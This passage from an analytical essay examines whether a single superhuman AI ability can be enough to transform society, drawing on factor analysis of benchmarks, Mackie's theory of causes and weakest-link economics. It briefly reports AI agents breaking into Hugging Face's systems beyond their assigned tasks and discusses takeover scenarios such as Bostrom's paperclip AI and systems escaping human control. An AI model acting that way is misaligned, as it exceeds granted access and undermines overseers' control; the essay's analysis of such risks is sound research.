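where G is the system's general level and eᵢ is the part specific to that ability. For a system with an average general level, G is 0, so the expected best score is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent abilities. If ρ is 0.5, the expected best of 1,000 scores falls from 3.24 to 2.29, and the chance that one exceeds 3 falls from 74 per cent to about 1 per cent. This also limits how many peaks we can create by splitting abilities more finely, because very similar skills are usually highly correlated. Listing multiplication separately for each number of digits makes the list longer but adds hardly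 any new peaks.

Measurement error has the opposite effect, making the best observed score too high. The ability with the highest test result is probably strong, but luck probably raised its score too. Suppose a system has 100 independent abilities, as in the table, and the test errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its best observed score will average 2.80, but the true score for that ability will average only 2.24. Retesting that ability with new questions would remove this bias. Without a retest, reporting the best of many results will tend to exaggerate what the system can do, which can cause false alarms in safety testing.

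### Choosing the abilities before the test

A peak-based rule therefore needs a list of abilities fixed before anyone sees the results. If the list has five abilities, the average system with independent scores has only a 0.7 per cent chance of scoring above 3 on at least one. If evaluators can keep adding abilities until one score stands out, a score above 3 means much less.

Evaluators should also choose the abilities for their consequences. Bostrom's superpowers and Sotala's crucial capabilities qualify because both lists name things that would give a system power. *A Definition of AGI* also fixes its list in advance, but it takes its ten domains from research on the structure of human intelligence. Those domains suit measuring how closely a machine matches a person, but an extraordinary score in one of them, such as memory, might have no important effect on society.

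Thinking about consequences also helps decide how finely to divide an ability. If the concern is a break-in at a hospital's network, the relevant capability is everything the system must do itself to get in. A superhuman score on one step matters much more if that step is what currently stops attackers.

### The evidence for a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explains this. Researchers have recently applied the same kind of analysis to AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They typically look for one underlying factor and calculate how much of the variation in scores it accounts for.

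A single factor often accounts for a large share of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more varied collection of tests and found only about half. But Epoch AI also found median correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between benchmarks, with little difference within and across categories.

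These results count against the idea that one ability will race ahead by itself, but there are several reasons to be cautious about them. One is that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any sample that spans several years will show high correlations. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so the passage of time explains some of the pattern but far from all.

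Findings about how abilities are related also depend on the choice of tests. *ADELE technical blog* argues that a set of tests must cover nearly all the relevant abilities to show how they are related, and that psychologists took decades to achieve this for people. It notes that one study of language models found a single factor while another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor but also some links between particular benchmarks that the factor did not explain.

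Krakauer thinks models have recently become more specialised, but his evidence for this is weaker than his evidence for the general factor. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, but the second figure comes from only four models. After removing the general factor from the five-benchmark data, he also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But his factor gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to almost zero, and if some are high, others have to be low. Even pure noise would therefore give an average correlation of about −0.25.

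Even a strong general factor could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and improve together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for the work each ability needs. A developer could then push one ability far ahead of the others by concentrating on it.

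Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation. It found a second, much smaller factor that separates models good at multi-step computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models were at the computer-task end, which fits Anthropic's focus on programming agents, and several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, were at the other. But this second factor was only borderline statistically significant.

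### A general factor does not make profiles even

Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in vision. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet every model scores 40 points higher in mathematics than in vision. If the best human experts score 75 in both, the third model is superhuman at mathematics and far below human experts at vision.

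The general factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes how the shape of one model's profile differs from a person's, so strong evidence for a general factor is not evidence against jaggedness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found roughly this combination in real systems, whose estimated profiles had similar shapes at different overall levels. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in most systems, while planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest.

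If abilities rise together in this way, how long a peak stands alone depends on how far the weaker abilities are from expert level and how fast they improve. In the example, vision needs another 35 points to reach expert level. At ten points a year, that takes three and a half years, which is plenty of time for the mathematical ability to have an effect on its own. If progress were ten times as fast, it would take about four months.

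### Specialist systems and general models with peaks

Studies of the general factor leave out the systems with the most isolated strengths. AlphaFold, for example, is excluded because it can't take a test of general knowledge or programming. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaFold or AlphaGo as superintelligent because each is superhuman in only one domain. Premise 1 is clearly true of such specialized systems, and whatever effect they have is good evidence of what one superhuman ability can do.

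Evidence from general models is harder to interpret. A language model that outperforms every expert at finding software flaws can also read instructions, write emails and make passable plans. If it caused a disaster, that would not show that the superhuman ability was enough without the ordinary ones. The same problem arises in Yudkowsky's protein scenario.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" systems, which surpass people in some ways and fall well short in others. Schneider puts today's chatbots in this group.

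### Why the unevenness may last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that AI's abilities may stay uneven for a long time. Leading models of 2024 correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Failures like this can disappear with the next model, so her argument depends more on four general reasons why some tasks are harder for AI than others.

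Her first reason is that some answers are much easier to check than others. Developers can train a model by having it attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed, as long as they have a good way to tell which ones did. This works well for mathematics and programming but is much harder for business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

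The second reason is context. A programmer can paste a codebase into an AI model because code is already text. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages research grants at a university and has to know how several awkward computer systems work, which official guidance is out of date, and whom to ask for an exception. Much of that knowledge is not written down.

The third source of unevenness is opponents. Scientists who use AI in their own laboratory have no reason to trick it, but a company's AI may have to deal with hackers, and a military one with an enemy who wants it to fail. The fourth is physical work. Robots can already mix and test some new materials, but Toner's husband, a chemist, spends much of his time building parts, finding that they don't quite work and trying again. She doubts that an AI without years of hands-on experience could advise him well, even over a video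 call.

The first reason fits recent results best. Genewein and colleagues list some of the most impressive achievements of 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux operating system. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the AI that found the flaws also validated them. The argument from context seems less likely to hold for long, because organisations that want to use AI have a strong reason to record what their staff know.

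Toner says only that the unevenness may last. She accepts that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it might remove its own weaknesses by automating AI research, as some people expect.

If she is right about the causes, abilities that are easy to check, involve mostly text and need no physical work will tend to become strong together, whereas the statistical model above scatters peaks at random. A model that improves at proving theorems will probably improve at programming too, while remaining poor at running a laboratory. Most likely, then, a group of related abilities, rather than a single one, will pass human experts while many others stay behind.

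### The human yardstick

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale can measure a system's intelligence without arbitrary choices. To produce one number, we would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one counts and combine the results. A different list with different weights could be just as reasonable and give a very different number. People seem general partly because we judge them on tasks and in places that suit them. A person can't find prey by sensing electric fields or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head.

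The general factor is compatible with this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses much information only to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Abilities are strongly correlated among language models, so one number can rank those models fairly well. It is much less useful for comparing a model with a person, because their profiles have different shapes. IQ tests have the same limitation. Language models can score above the human average, but a high score is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

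Genewein and colleagues leave open whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or only a result of comparing AI with humans. The second possibility has some merit, because people would also look extremely jagged if we compared them with a pocket calculator. They can recognise thousands of faces but find long division difficult.

The answer makes little difference to premise 1. A system gains power by doing something better than the people who compete with it or defend against it, so the relevant comparison is with humans. Even a system that improved at the same rate on every task could overtake people at some tasks years before others, because people are not equally good at all of them.

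## What people and tools must supply for one capability to be sufficient

A system far ahead of people at one thing still needs everything else that an outcome requires. Some of this may come from the system's own weaker abilities, and the rest has to come from people, other software or favourable circumstances. Premise 3 assumes that all of it will be available. Ordinary causes also depend on their surroundings, and a philosopher's account of them helps clarify what "sufficient" can reasonably mean here.

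### A cause is usually part of a larger condition

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for the fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was also not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire with nothing flammable nearby or with a good sprinkler in the right place. The sufficient condition was the short-circuit together with flammable material, the absence of a sprinkler and probably other things. Without the short-circuit, the rest of that combination would not have started a fire. Mackie therefore calls the short-circuit an *inus condition*, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

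Let A be the short-circuit, X the rest of the combination and Y all the other combinations that would start a fire. A fire then occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y.

For example, an AI system might have superhuman skill at finding flaws in software. That skill would lead to a break-in only if other conditions also held, including a target that runs the flawed software, someone who wants to attack it, a way to reach it, and the lack of a timely repair. Attackers could also break in without that skill, such as by using a stolen password.

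"One capability is enough" can mean that the formula is "A or Y", so that the ability produces the outcome whatever else is true. Mackie's account allows for causes like this, but it is hard to think of an AI ability that would be one, because even a perfect hacker needs a computer to break into. More plausibly, it means that X, the other conditions the ability needs, is already in place, so that adding the ability is enough, just as a spark is enough to cause an explosion in a room full of gas.

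That second meaning makes the claim easy to abuse. Mackie holds that we always look for a cause within a *causal field*, a background that we take as given. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Mackie thinks it is largely arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the field, as long as we don't do both at once. So anyone can make a single AI ability "sufficient" by treating the staff, money and laboratory as part of the field. That is fair if those things are available and will remain so. But an ability that is sufficient where anyone can order DNA may stop being sufficient once suppliers screen their customers.

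An ability can also be a cause without making a difference to the outcome. In one of Mackie's examples, two members of a gang commit a crime, but if they hadn't, their boss would have sent others. We would still say that the two caused it. Similarly, an intelligence agency might use an AI to find a flaw that its own specialists would have found anyway. To show that the AI made a difference, we need to know that nothing else available could have replaced it.

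The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes a well-known problem with Mackie's account. Factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, and workers in London go home a moment later. Mackie's account counts the hooters as a cause of the workers leaving, although both events happen because it is five o'clock. The same mistake would be easy to make about AI, since language models' abilities tend to rise together. If every model that could plan a break-in also had superhuman scores in mathematics, mathematics might look like part of the sufficient condition even if it contributed nothing. A better test is to remove the ability, leave everything else alone and see whether the outcome still happens. Mackie attempted a similar repair, which relies on the fact that silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep anyone in London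 at work.

### Giving each task to whoever does it better

Mackie's conditions either hold or don't, but people and AI systems succeed at tasks only some of the time. *On Jaggedness* (Dominic Coey, 2026) allows for this with a simple model in which a job consists of several tasks and its output is the product of the performance on each. If performance means the chance of success, the product is the chance that the whole job succeeds.

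Let hᵢ be the human success rate on task i and aᵢ the AI's. If we can cheaply divide the job and give each task to whichever does it better, the chance of success is

max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ).

Coey calls dividing the job this way "scaffolding". The table applies the formula to an invented job with five tasks, where the AI is nearly perfect at task 1 and mediocre at the others.

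| Who does the job | Task 1 | Each of tasks 2 to 5 | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 33% |
| AI alone | 0.999 | 0.5 | 6% |
| People and AI | 0.999 | 0.8 | 41% |
| People alone, if task 1 is very hard for them | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| People and AI, if task 1 is very hard for people | 0.999 | 0.8 | 41% |

The AI is equally good in both cases, and the team ends up with the same 41 per cent chance of success. But if people were already good at task 1, the AI raises the team's chance by only a quarter, whereas if they nearly always failed at it, the AI makes success 100 times as likely. As long as people do the other four tasks, the improvement is a₁/h₁, because the success rates on those tasks don't change. A peak therefore matters most on the step where people are worst. If people succeed at task 1 only 1 per cent of the time, an AI that manages it half the time still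 raises the overall chance of success from 0.4 to 20 per cent.

Even if the AI performed task 1 perfectly, this team would complete the whole job at most 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), because it succeeds at each of the other four tasks only 80 per cent of the time. With the same AI, a more skilled team that succeeded at each of those four tasks 95 per cent of the time would reach 81 per cent. Economists have studied in detail how the success of a job depends on its weaker parts.

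Moving work between people and AI also lowers the chance of success. Suppose each handover, one to the AI and one back, removes a tenth of that chance. The 41 per cent then falls to 33 per cent. This wipes out nearly all the benefit if people were good at task 1, but the AI is still an enormous help if they were very bad at it.

Some jobs can't be divided task by task. Coey points out that we may then have to give whole groups of tasks to either people or AI, and that the gains will be small if each group mixes tasks the AI does well with tasks it does badly. Suppose tasks 1, 2 and 3 have to stay together. The AI completes all three 25 per cent of the time (0.999 × 0.5 × 0.5) and people 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), so people keep all three, and the AI's skill at task 1 goes unused. If people succeed at task 1 only 1 per cent of the time, it is worth giving the group to the AI, but the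 whole job then succeeds 16 per cent of the time, instead of the 41 per cent possible if the AI could do task 1 alone and people did the rest.

The order of a job's steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that when steps depend on one another, the share of them that AI can do may be a misleading guide to its effect. An AI that is good at two steps can do both before handing the work back if they are consecutive, but it needs more handovers if they are at opposite ends of the job.

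### Knowing when to use the AI

Coey's formula gives every task to the better performer, but in practice someone has to know who is better at each task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much difference knowing this makes. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people recruited online, on questions about science, long documents, factual searches and deception. On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 per cent.

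The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored 77.8 per cent. The best method of choosing by confidence scored 69.3 per cent, barely better than the AI alone, mainly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting up the questions on which the AI was least confident and having people answer only the parts it found hard. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on long documents, made no difference on deception questions and lowered it by almost 42 points on very hard science questions. On the deception questions, the AI that did the splitting focused on the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and none of its sub-questions were about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

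The participants were not experts, and a different model might give different results. The experiment also tested an unusually hard kind of cooperation, in which the better performer changed from one question to the next. By contrast, it is obvious that AlphaFold should predict a protein's shape and a chemist should do the lab work. Real teams probably come closest to Coey's formula when the AI is strong at a whole, recognisable task.

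People do worse when an AI's abilities are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. An AI that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it will fail.

A person may stop adding value to a partnership with an AI as the AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what the person already knows. A weak AI can make this person's judgements worse, and a strong enough AI does better without the person. The pair does better than either alone only when the AI's ability is between these two levels, and if the person misjudges the overlap badly enough, no such range exists. This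 result applies to judgements that either could make alone, so it is weaker evidence that an AI could do without people who supply money, equipment or legal permission.

### Who can supply the rest

A person who wants the outcome is often the easiest source of the capabilities an AI lacks. In Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In one variation, the AI is a "planning zombie", which carries out instructions extremely well but cannot plan or understand its situation. A person who wants power supplies the strategy and runs many copies of the system. Most of humanity could then lose control of its future as completely as in the original story.

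The person and the AI together still have everything Carlsmith requires: advanced capability, planning and an understanding of power. But it matters which of them supplies each one. If a person can supply the planning, the danger may arrive before anyone builds an AI that plans well. It may also be easier to stop, because one person can closely direct only a limited number of systems, and ordinary policing can catch people who buy equipment or recruit accomplices. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, could not plan, so its makers had to do years of planning and detailed intelligence work.

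Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject any universal checklist of dangerous properties because the properties that matter depend on the scenario. If an AI is to cause a catastrophe by itself, its autonomy, its access to the outside world and the weakness of the safeguards around it matter as well as its capability. But when a person misuses an AI, the AI may need very little autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that exceptional performance on one cognitive task is not evidence of a complete route to extinction, because each step needs its own argument.

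Other software could also supply what an AI lacks. A language model that is poor at predicting protein shapes can call a program that predicts them well, and several AI agents can divide a job between them. But *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) treats coordination as an ability separate from skill at the tasks. In its example of a human firm, a coordinator who does little coding or writing makes six specialists more productive. It also describes a possible "supercompetent" AI that is better than every human at the firm's tasks but not good enough at coordination for larger teams to bring increasing returns.

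The same paper cites a 2025 finding that teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks in a range of benchmarks. They misunderstood one another, lost information when passing work on and checked results badly. Those rates may be out of date. The paper also mentions AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of simply carrying out their assigned tasks. Software that supplies a missing ability may therefore also do things nobody asked for.

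Institutions often have to supply the missing parts for beneficial outcomes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* draws on earlier research that found information technology raised productivity mainly where firms also changed how they organised their work. Reorganising usually takes time, but firms have good reason to do it. Coey expects them to break messy jobs into tasks that suit AI, and to create new sequences of tasks that AI does well from start to finish. An ability that has little effect at first could therefore have a much larger effect later, even if the AI never improves.

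### How much breadth the AI itself needs

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, consider how much general ability a system needs before its strongest skills matter. The paper comes from Google DeepMind but gives its writers' opinions, not company policy. They think highly jagged systems, whose skills are very uneven, might transform society long before any AI is competent across all skills, but they mean systems that already have some general ability, which they call a "floor".

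They think a system is less likely to have a large impact if that floor stays at "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, even if the system is very strong in a few areas. Brilliant mathematical reasoning may achieve little without some minimum of memory or planning. They also argue that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning and knowledge of the field as well as any special talent. They suggest watching the floor as well as the peaks, because a rising floor makes new peaks more likely and may show that a system is becoming able to carry out complicated plans.

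Morris and colleagues offer these ideas as untested hypotheses. The five-task example suggests when they are likely to be right. Suppose the AI's partners are unskilled and succeed 1 per cent of the time at task 1 and 20 per cent of the time at each of the others. If the AI can do only task 1, the job succeeds 0.16 per cent of the time. If it can also do each of the other tasks half the time, the job succeeds 6 per cent of the time, or about 39 times as often. But a team that already succeeds 80 per cent of the time at each of the other tasks gains nothing from an AI that succeeds at them only half the time. The AI's ability at the other tasks therefore matters most for unskilled users and for systems that act alone, while an expert laboratory could make good use of a system with only one capability.

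More breadth can also make a system safer. Coey describes an AI that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging whether the person asking means harm. The missing judgement helps make harm possible, like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's example of a house fire. Morris and colleagues similarly worry about systems with superhuman skill in a narrow area but too little common sense to use it safely. But they also think a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control, because it would keep needing people to make up for its weaknesses.

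They also propose a "jaggedness index", which measures how widely a model's scores, compared with people's, are spread around their average. In their example, the index falls from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, because visual reasoning improved even more than mathematics did. A model's strongest ability can therefore keep improving while its index falls. The method also caps extreme scores, for example at three standard deviations from the human average, which would hide how far a superhuman ability exceeded human performance.

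### Any one sufficient bundle

If a great strength usually needs a few ordinary abilities beside it, the right test is whether the system, with whatever help it has, possesses every ability in at least one sufficient bundle, not how high its maximum or minimum score is. Mackie's formula has this structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a "disjunction of conjunctions". John Hauser and co-authors used the same idea in marketing research in 2010 to model how shoppers decide which products to consider. For example, a shopper might consider any camera that is cheap and light, or any that is waterproof, whatever it costs.

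For each bundle, we divide each score by the threshold for that ability and take the lowest result. The system passes if the highest of these results, across all the bundles, is at least 1:

max over bundles of [min over abilities in the bundle of (score ÷ threshold)] ≥ 1.

This rule is disjunctive when every bundle contains a single ability and conjunctive when there is only one bundle. Kohli and Jedidi's at-least-t rule is the special case in which any t abilities form a bundle.

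Suppose an outcome requires either a score of 250 on the first ability, or 150 on the first and 80 on the second. Of the three invented systems with the same average, the specialist (300, 0, 0) meets the first condition and the uneven system (180, 90, 30) meets the second. The generalist (100, 100, 100) meets neither. If the threshold of 250 rose to 350, the specialist would fail too, unless a person or another program supplied the second ability at a level of 80.

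With enough bundles to choose from, someone could justify almost any verdict, so evaluators should fix the bundles and their background conditions in advance, as they should the list of abilities. Hauser and his co-authors faced a similar problem and favoured simple rules with few combinations.

The list of bundles also shows where prevention would do the most good. Mackie notes that the yellow fever virus is part of every condition sufficient for yellow fever, so keeping the virus out of people's blood prevents the disease. Similarly, controlling a material would prevent a catastrophe if every bundle for it included access to that material, but if only one did, an attacker could use another bundle.

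## Tasks decided by the best part and tasks decided by the weakest

A quiz team needs only one member who knows the answer, but climbers roped together can go no faster than the slowest of them. In 1972 the social psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by differences like this. His classification also applies to the abilities of one AI system, or to a team of people and machines.

### Groups, dykes and missiles

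In Steiner's *disjunctive* tasks, the group submits one solution. doc.surf's *Steiner's taxonomy of tasks* gives the examples of choosing one person's answer to a maths problem and choosing one art project to represent a school. In *conjunctive* tasks, everyone has to contribute, and the poorest performer determines the result. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes an assembly line on which each worker inserts one screw, so the line can move only as fast as the slowest worker. In *additive* tasks, such as shovelling snow or a tug of war, the contributions add up.

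According to *Task performance*, a set of university course notes on Steiner, a group should outperform its best member on an additive task and match that member on a disjunctive one. Real groups often do worse. For example, one member may solve a maths problem but fail to convince the others, so the group matches its best member only if it can recognise the best answer.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a similar distinction in 1983 for public goods, which benefit a whole community once somebody provides them. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each resident builds a dyke along part of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so building the others higher is a waste. Hirshleifer's opposite example was a ring of anti-missile batteries firing at one nuclear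 missile headed for a city. A single hit saves the city, even if every other battery misses.

Defending Anarchia is a *weakest-link task*, whose result depends on the worst-performed part, while shooting down the missile is a *best-shot task*, whose result depends on the single best attempt. If xᵢ is person i's contribution, the community gets min(x₁, …, xₙ) on the island and max(x₁, …, xₙ) in the city. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to Hirshleifer's earlier paper, shows how to describe cases between a sum and a minimum. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The result is the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.

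People also have different reasons to contribute to the two kinds of task. Someone on Anarchia who builds nothing leaves his own land to flood, but a battery crew can hope that another crew will hit the missile. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to leave the work to others least often in weakest-link tasks and most often in best-shot tasks, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. So even when one excellent attempt would be enough, it may not happen, because everyone would rather use the result than do the work.

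Varian found in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that adding people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the lowest effort. In the second case, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work very burdensome and does little of it.

### O-rings and weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launching in record cold, which had made the rubber seals between its parts, called O-rings, brittle enough to leak. The economist Michael Kremer named his O-ring theory of economic development (1993) after the accident. In his model a product requires n tasks, a worker does task i with quality qᵢ between 0 and 1, and expected output is proportional to

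q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Coey's model of a job as a series of tasks has the same form. If each of ten tasks is done at a quality of 0.95, the product is 0.60. Making one task perfect raises the product only to 0.63, but improving all ten to 0.99 raises it to 0.90. Since quality can't go above 1, a system that is far better than needed at one task adds nothing beyond doing that task perfectly.

Improving one task also raises the product more when the other tasks go well. If a system raises one task from 0.5 to 1 while the other nine are at 0.95, the product rises by 0.32. If the other nine are at 0.5, it rises by only 0.001. Kremer used this effect to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together.

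The Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied the idea of weak links to whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

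### How easily one input replaces another

Economists often describe these cases with one formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + … + aₙxₙ^r)^(1/r).

Here Y is total output, n is the number of tasks, xᵢ is the amount of task i done, and aᵢ is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1. r determines how well one task can make up for another, and the *elasticity of substitution* is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent change in the relative price of two inputs leads producers to change the ratio they use by about 2 per cent.

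Suppose every xᵢ is 1, so that Y is also 1. Then a task with a weight of 1 per cent becomes a million times more productive, while nothing else changes. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.99 + 0.01/1,000,000) ≈ 1.01.

If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and

Y = (0.99 + 0.01 × 1,000)² ≈ 121.

So the same improvement raises output by 1 per cent in one economy and about 120-fold in the other.

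| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | 0 | 1 (the minimum) |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 121 |
| 1 | Infinite | 10,001 (a weighted sum) |
| Towards +∞ | Outside the usual range | 1,000,000 (the maximum) |

Even when tasks are perfect substitutes (r = 1), output is a sum, so every task still counts. Output approaches the maximum only as r rises past 1 towards infinity. Economists usually rule out values above 1 because they make extremes better than mixtures. With two equally weighted tasks and r = 2, doing 10 of one and none of the other gives an output of 7.1, while doing 5 of each gives only 5. Favouring extremes would be strange for food and housing, but it is sensible for attempts at a proof, because one finished proof is worth more than two half-finished ones.

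To estimate the effect of AI on growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, assume that the elasticity between tasks is only 0.3. If a group of tasks makes up a share s of the economy and becomes infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent, or by 2 per cent if σ were 0.5. If the work that became infinitely productive were half of all paid labour, or a third of the economy, the formula gives a gain of about 19 per cent. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple. With σ at 0.3 again, infinite productivity in 95 per cent of tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improved at the other 5 per cent.

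So the outcome depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a review of many estimates of how easily machines replace labour, and the other estimates they cite are also well below 1. They add that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, although computing power grew enormously. If computers were good substitutes for everything else, their share should have risen. But with an elasticity of 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks, that growth should have cut the share to almost nothing. It probably fell much less than that because computers took over more kinds of work.

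This fits Jones and Tonetti's findings. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if existing machines had improved as fast as they did. Most of the benefit came from using fast-improving machines for more tasks. The estimate is shaky, though, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly each industry had automated its tasks. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but the gap falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure.

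In Jones and Tonetti's forecast based on American business as a whole, AI raises growth from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines can do the last remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Its forecast is higher because it predicts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links. Neither side relies on a single superhuman ability. The optimists expect AI to take over nearly all tasks soon.

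GDP may also not measure everything a single strong ability could do. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), the economist Timothy Taylor accepts Jones's case for slow growth but suggests that AI-based medical research might give people several more decades of healthy life. That could matter far more to them than the research's effect on total output.

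### When one outstanding ability is enough

A system that succeeds at a task only 1 per cent of the time can still be excellent for a search in which one success is enough, because it has a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). But a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time can be useless for work in which every step has to go right, because it has only a 0.7 per cent chance of getting through 500 independent steps without a failure (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

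A simple calculation shows what else a search needs. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the cost of making and checking it, and L the harm done by a failure. Someone who keeps trying until the first success makes 1/p attempts on average, of which (1 − p)/p fail. If m people can each get a value of V from the result, the search is worthwhile when

m × V > [c + (1 − p) × L] / p.

If p is 1 per cent, each attempt costs $10 and failures do no harm, a success costs $1,000 on average. If each failure instead does $1 million of harm, the average cost rises by $99 million. Copying makes m large, so one success can pay for thousands of failures.

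The calculation assumes that the checks never accept a failure. If a check wrongly passes 1 per cent of failures, about half of the results that pass will be wrong, because failures are 99 times as common as successes. The result must also be useful without large improvements elsewhere, and whether it is depends on how easily other inputs can be replaced.

| Condition | Finding a proof | Finding a drug compound | Running a hospital |
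|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Yes | Yes, for a candidate drug | No, every patient needs care |
| Success is cheap to verify | Yes, if a computer can check the proof | In the laboratory, but not in patients | Often not |
| Others can copy the result | Yes | Yes, once a factory can make it | Only some methods |
| Failures cost little | Yes | In the laboratory, but not in patients | No |
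| Other inputs are replaceable | Mostly | During the search, but not in treatment | No, drugs can't replace nurses |

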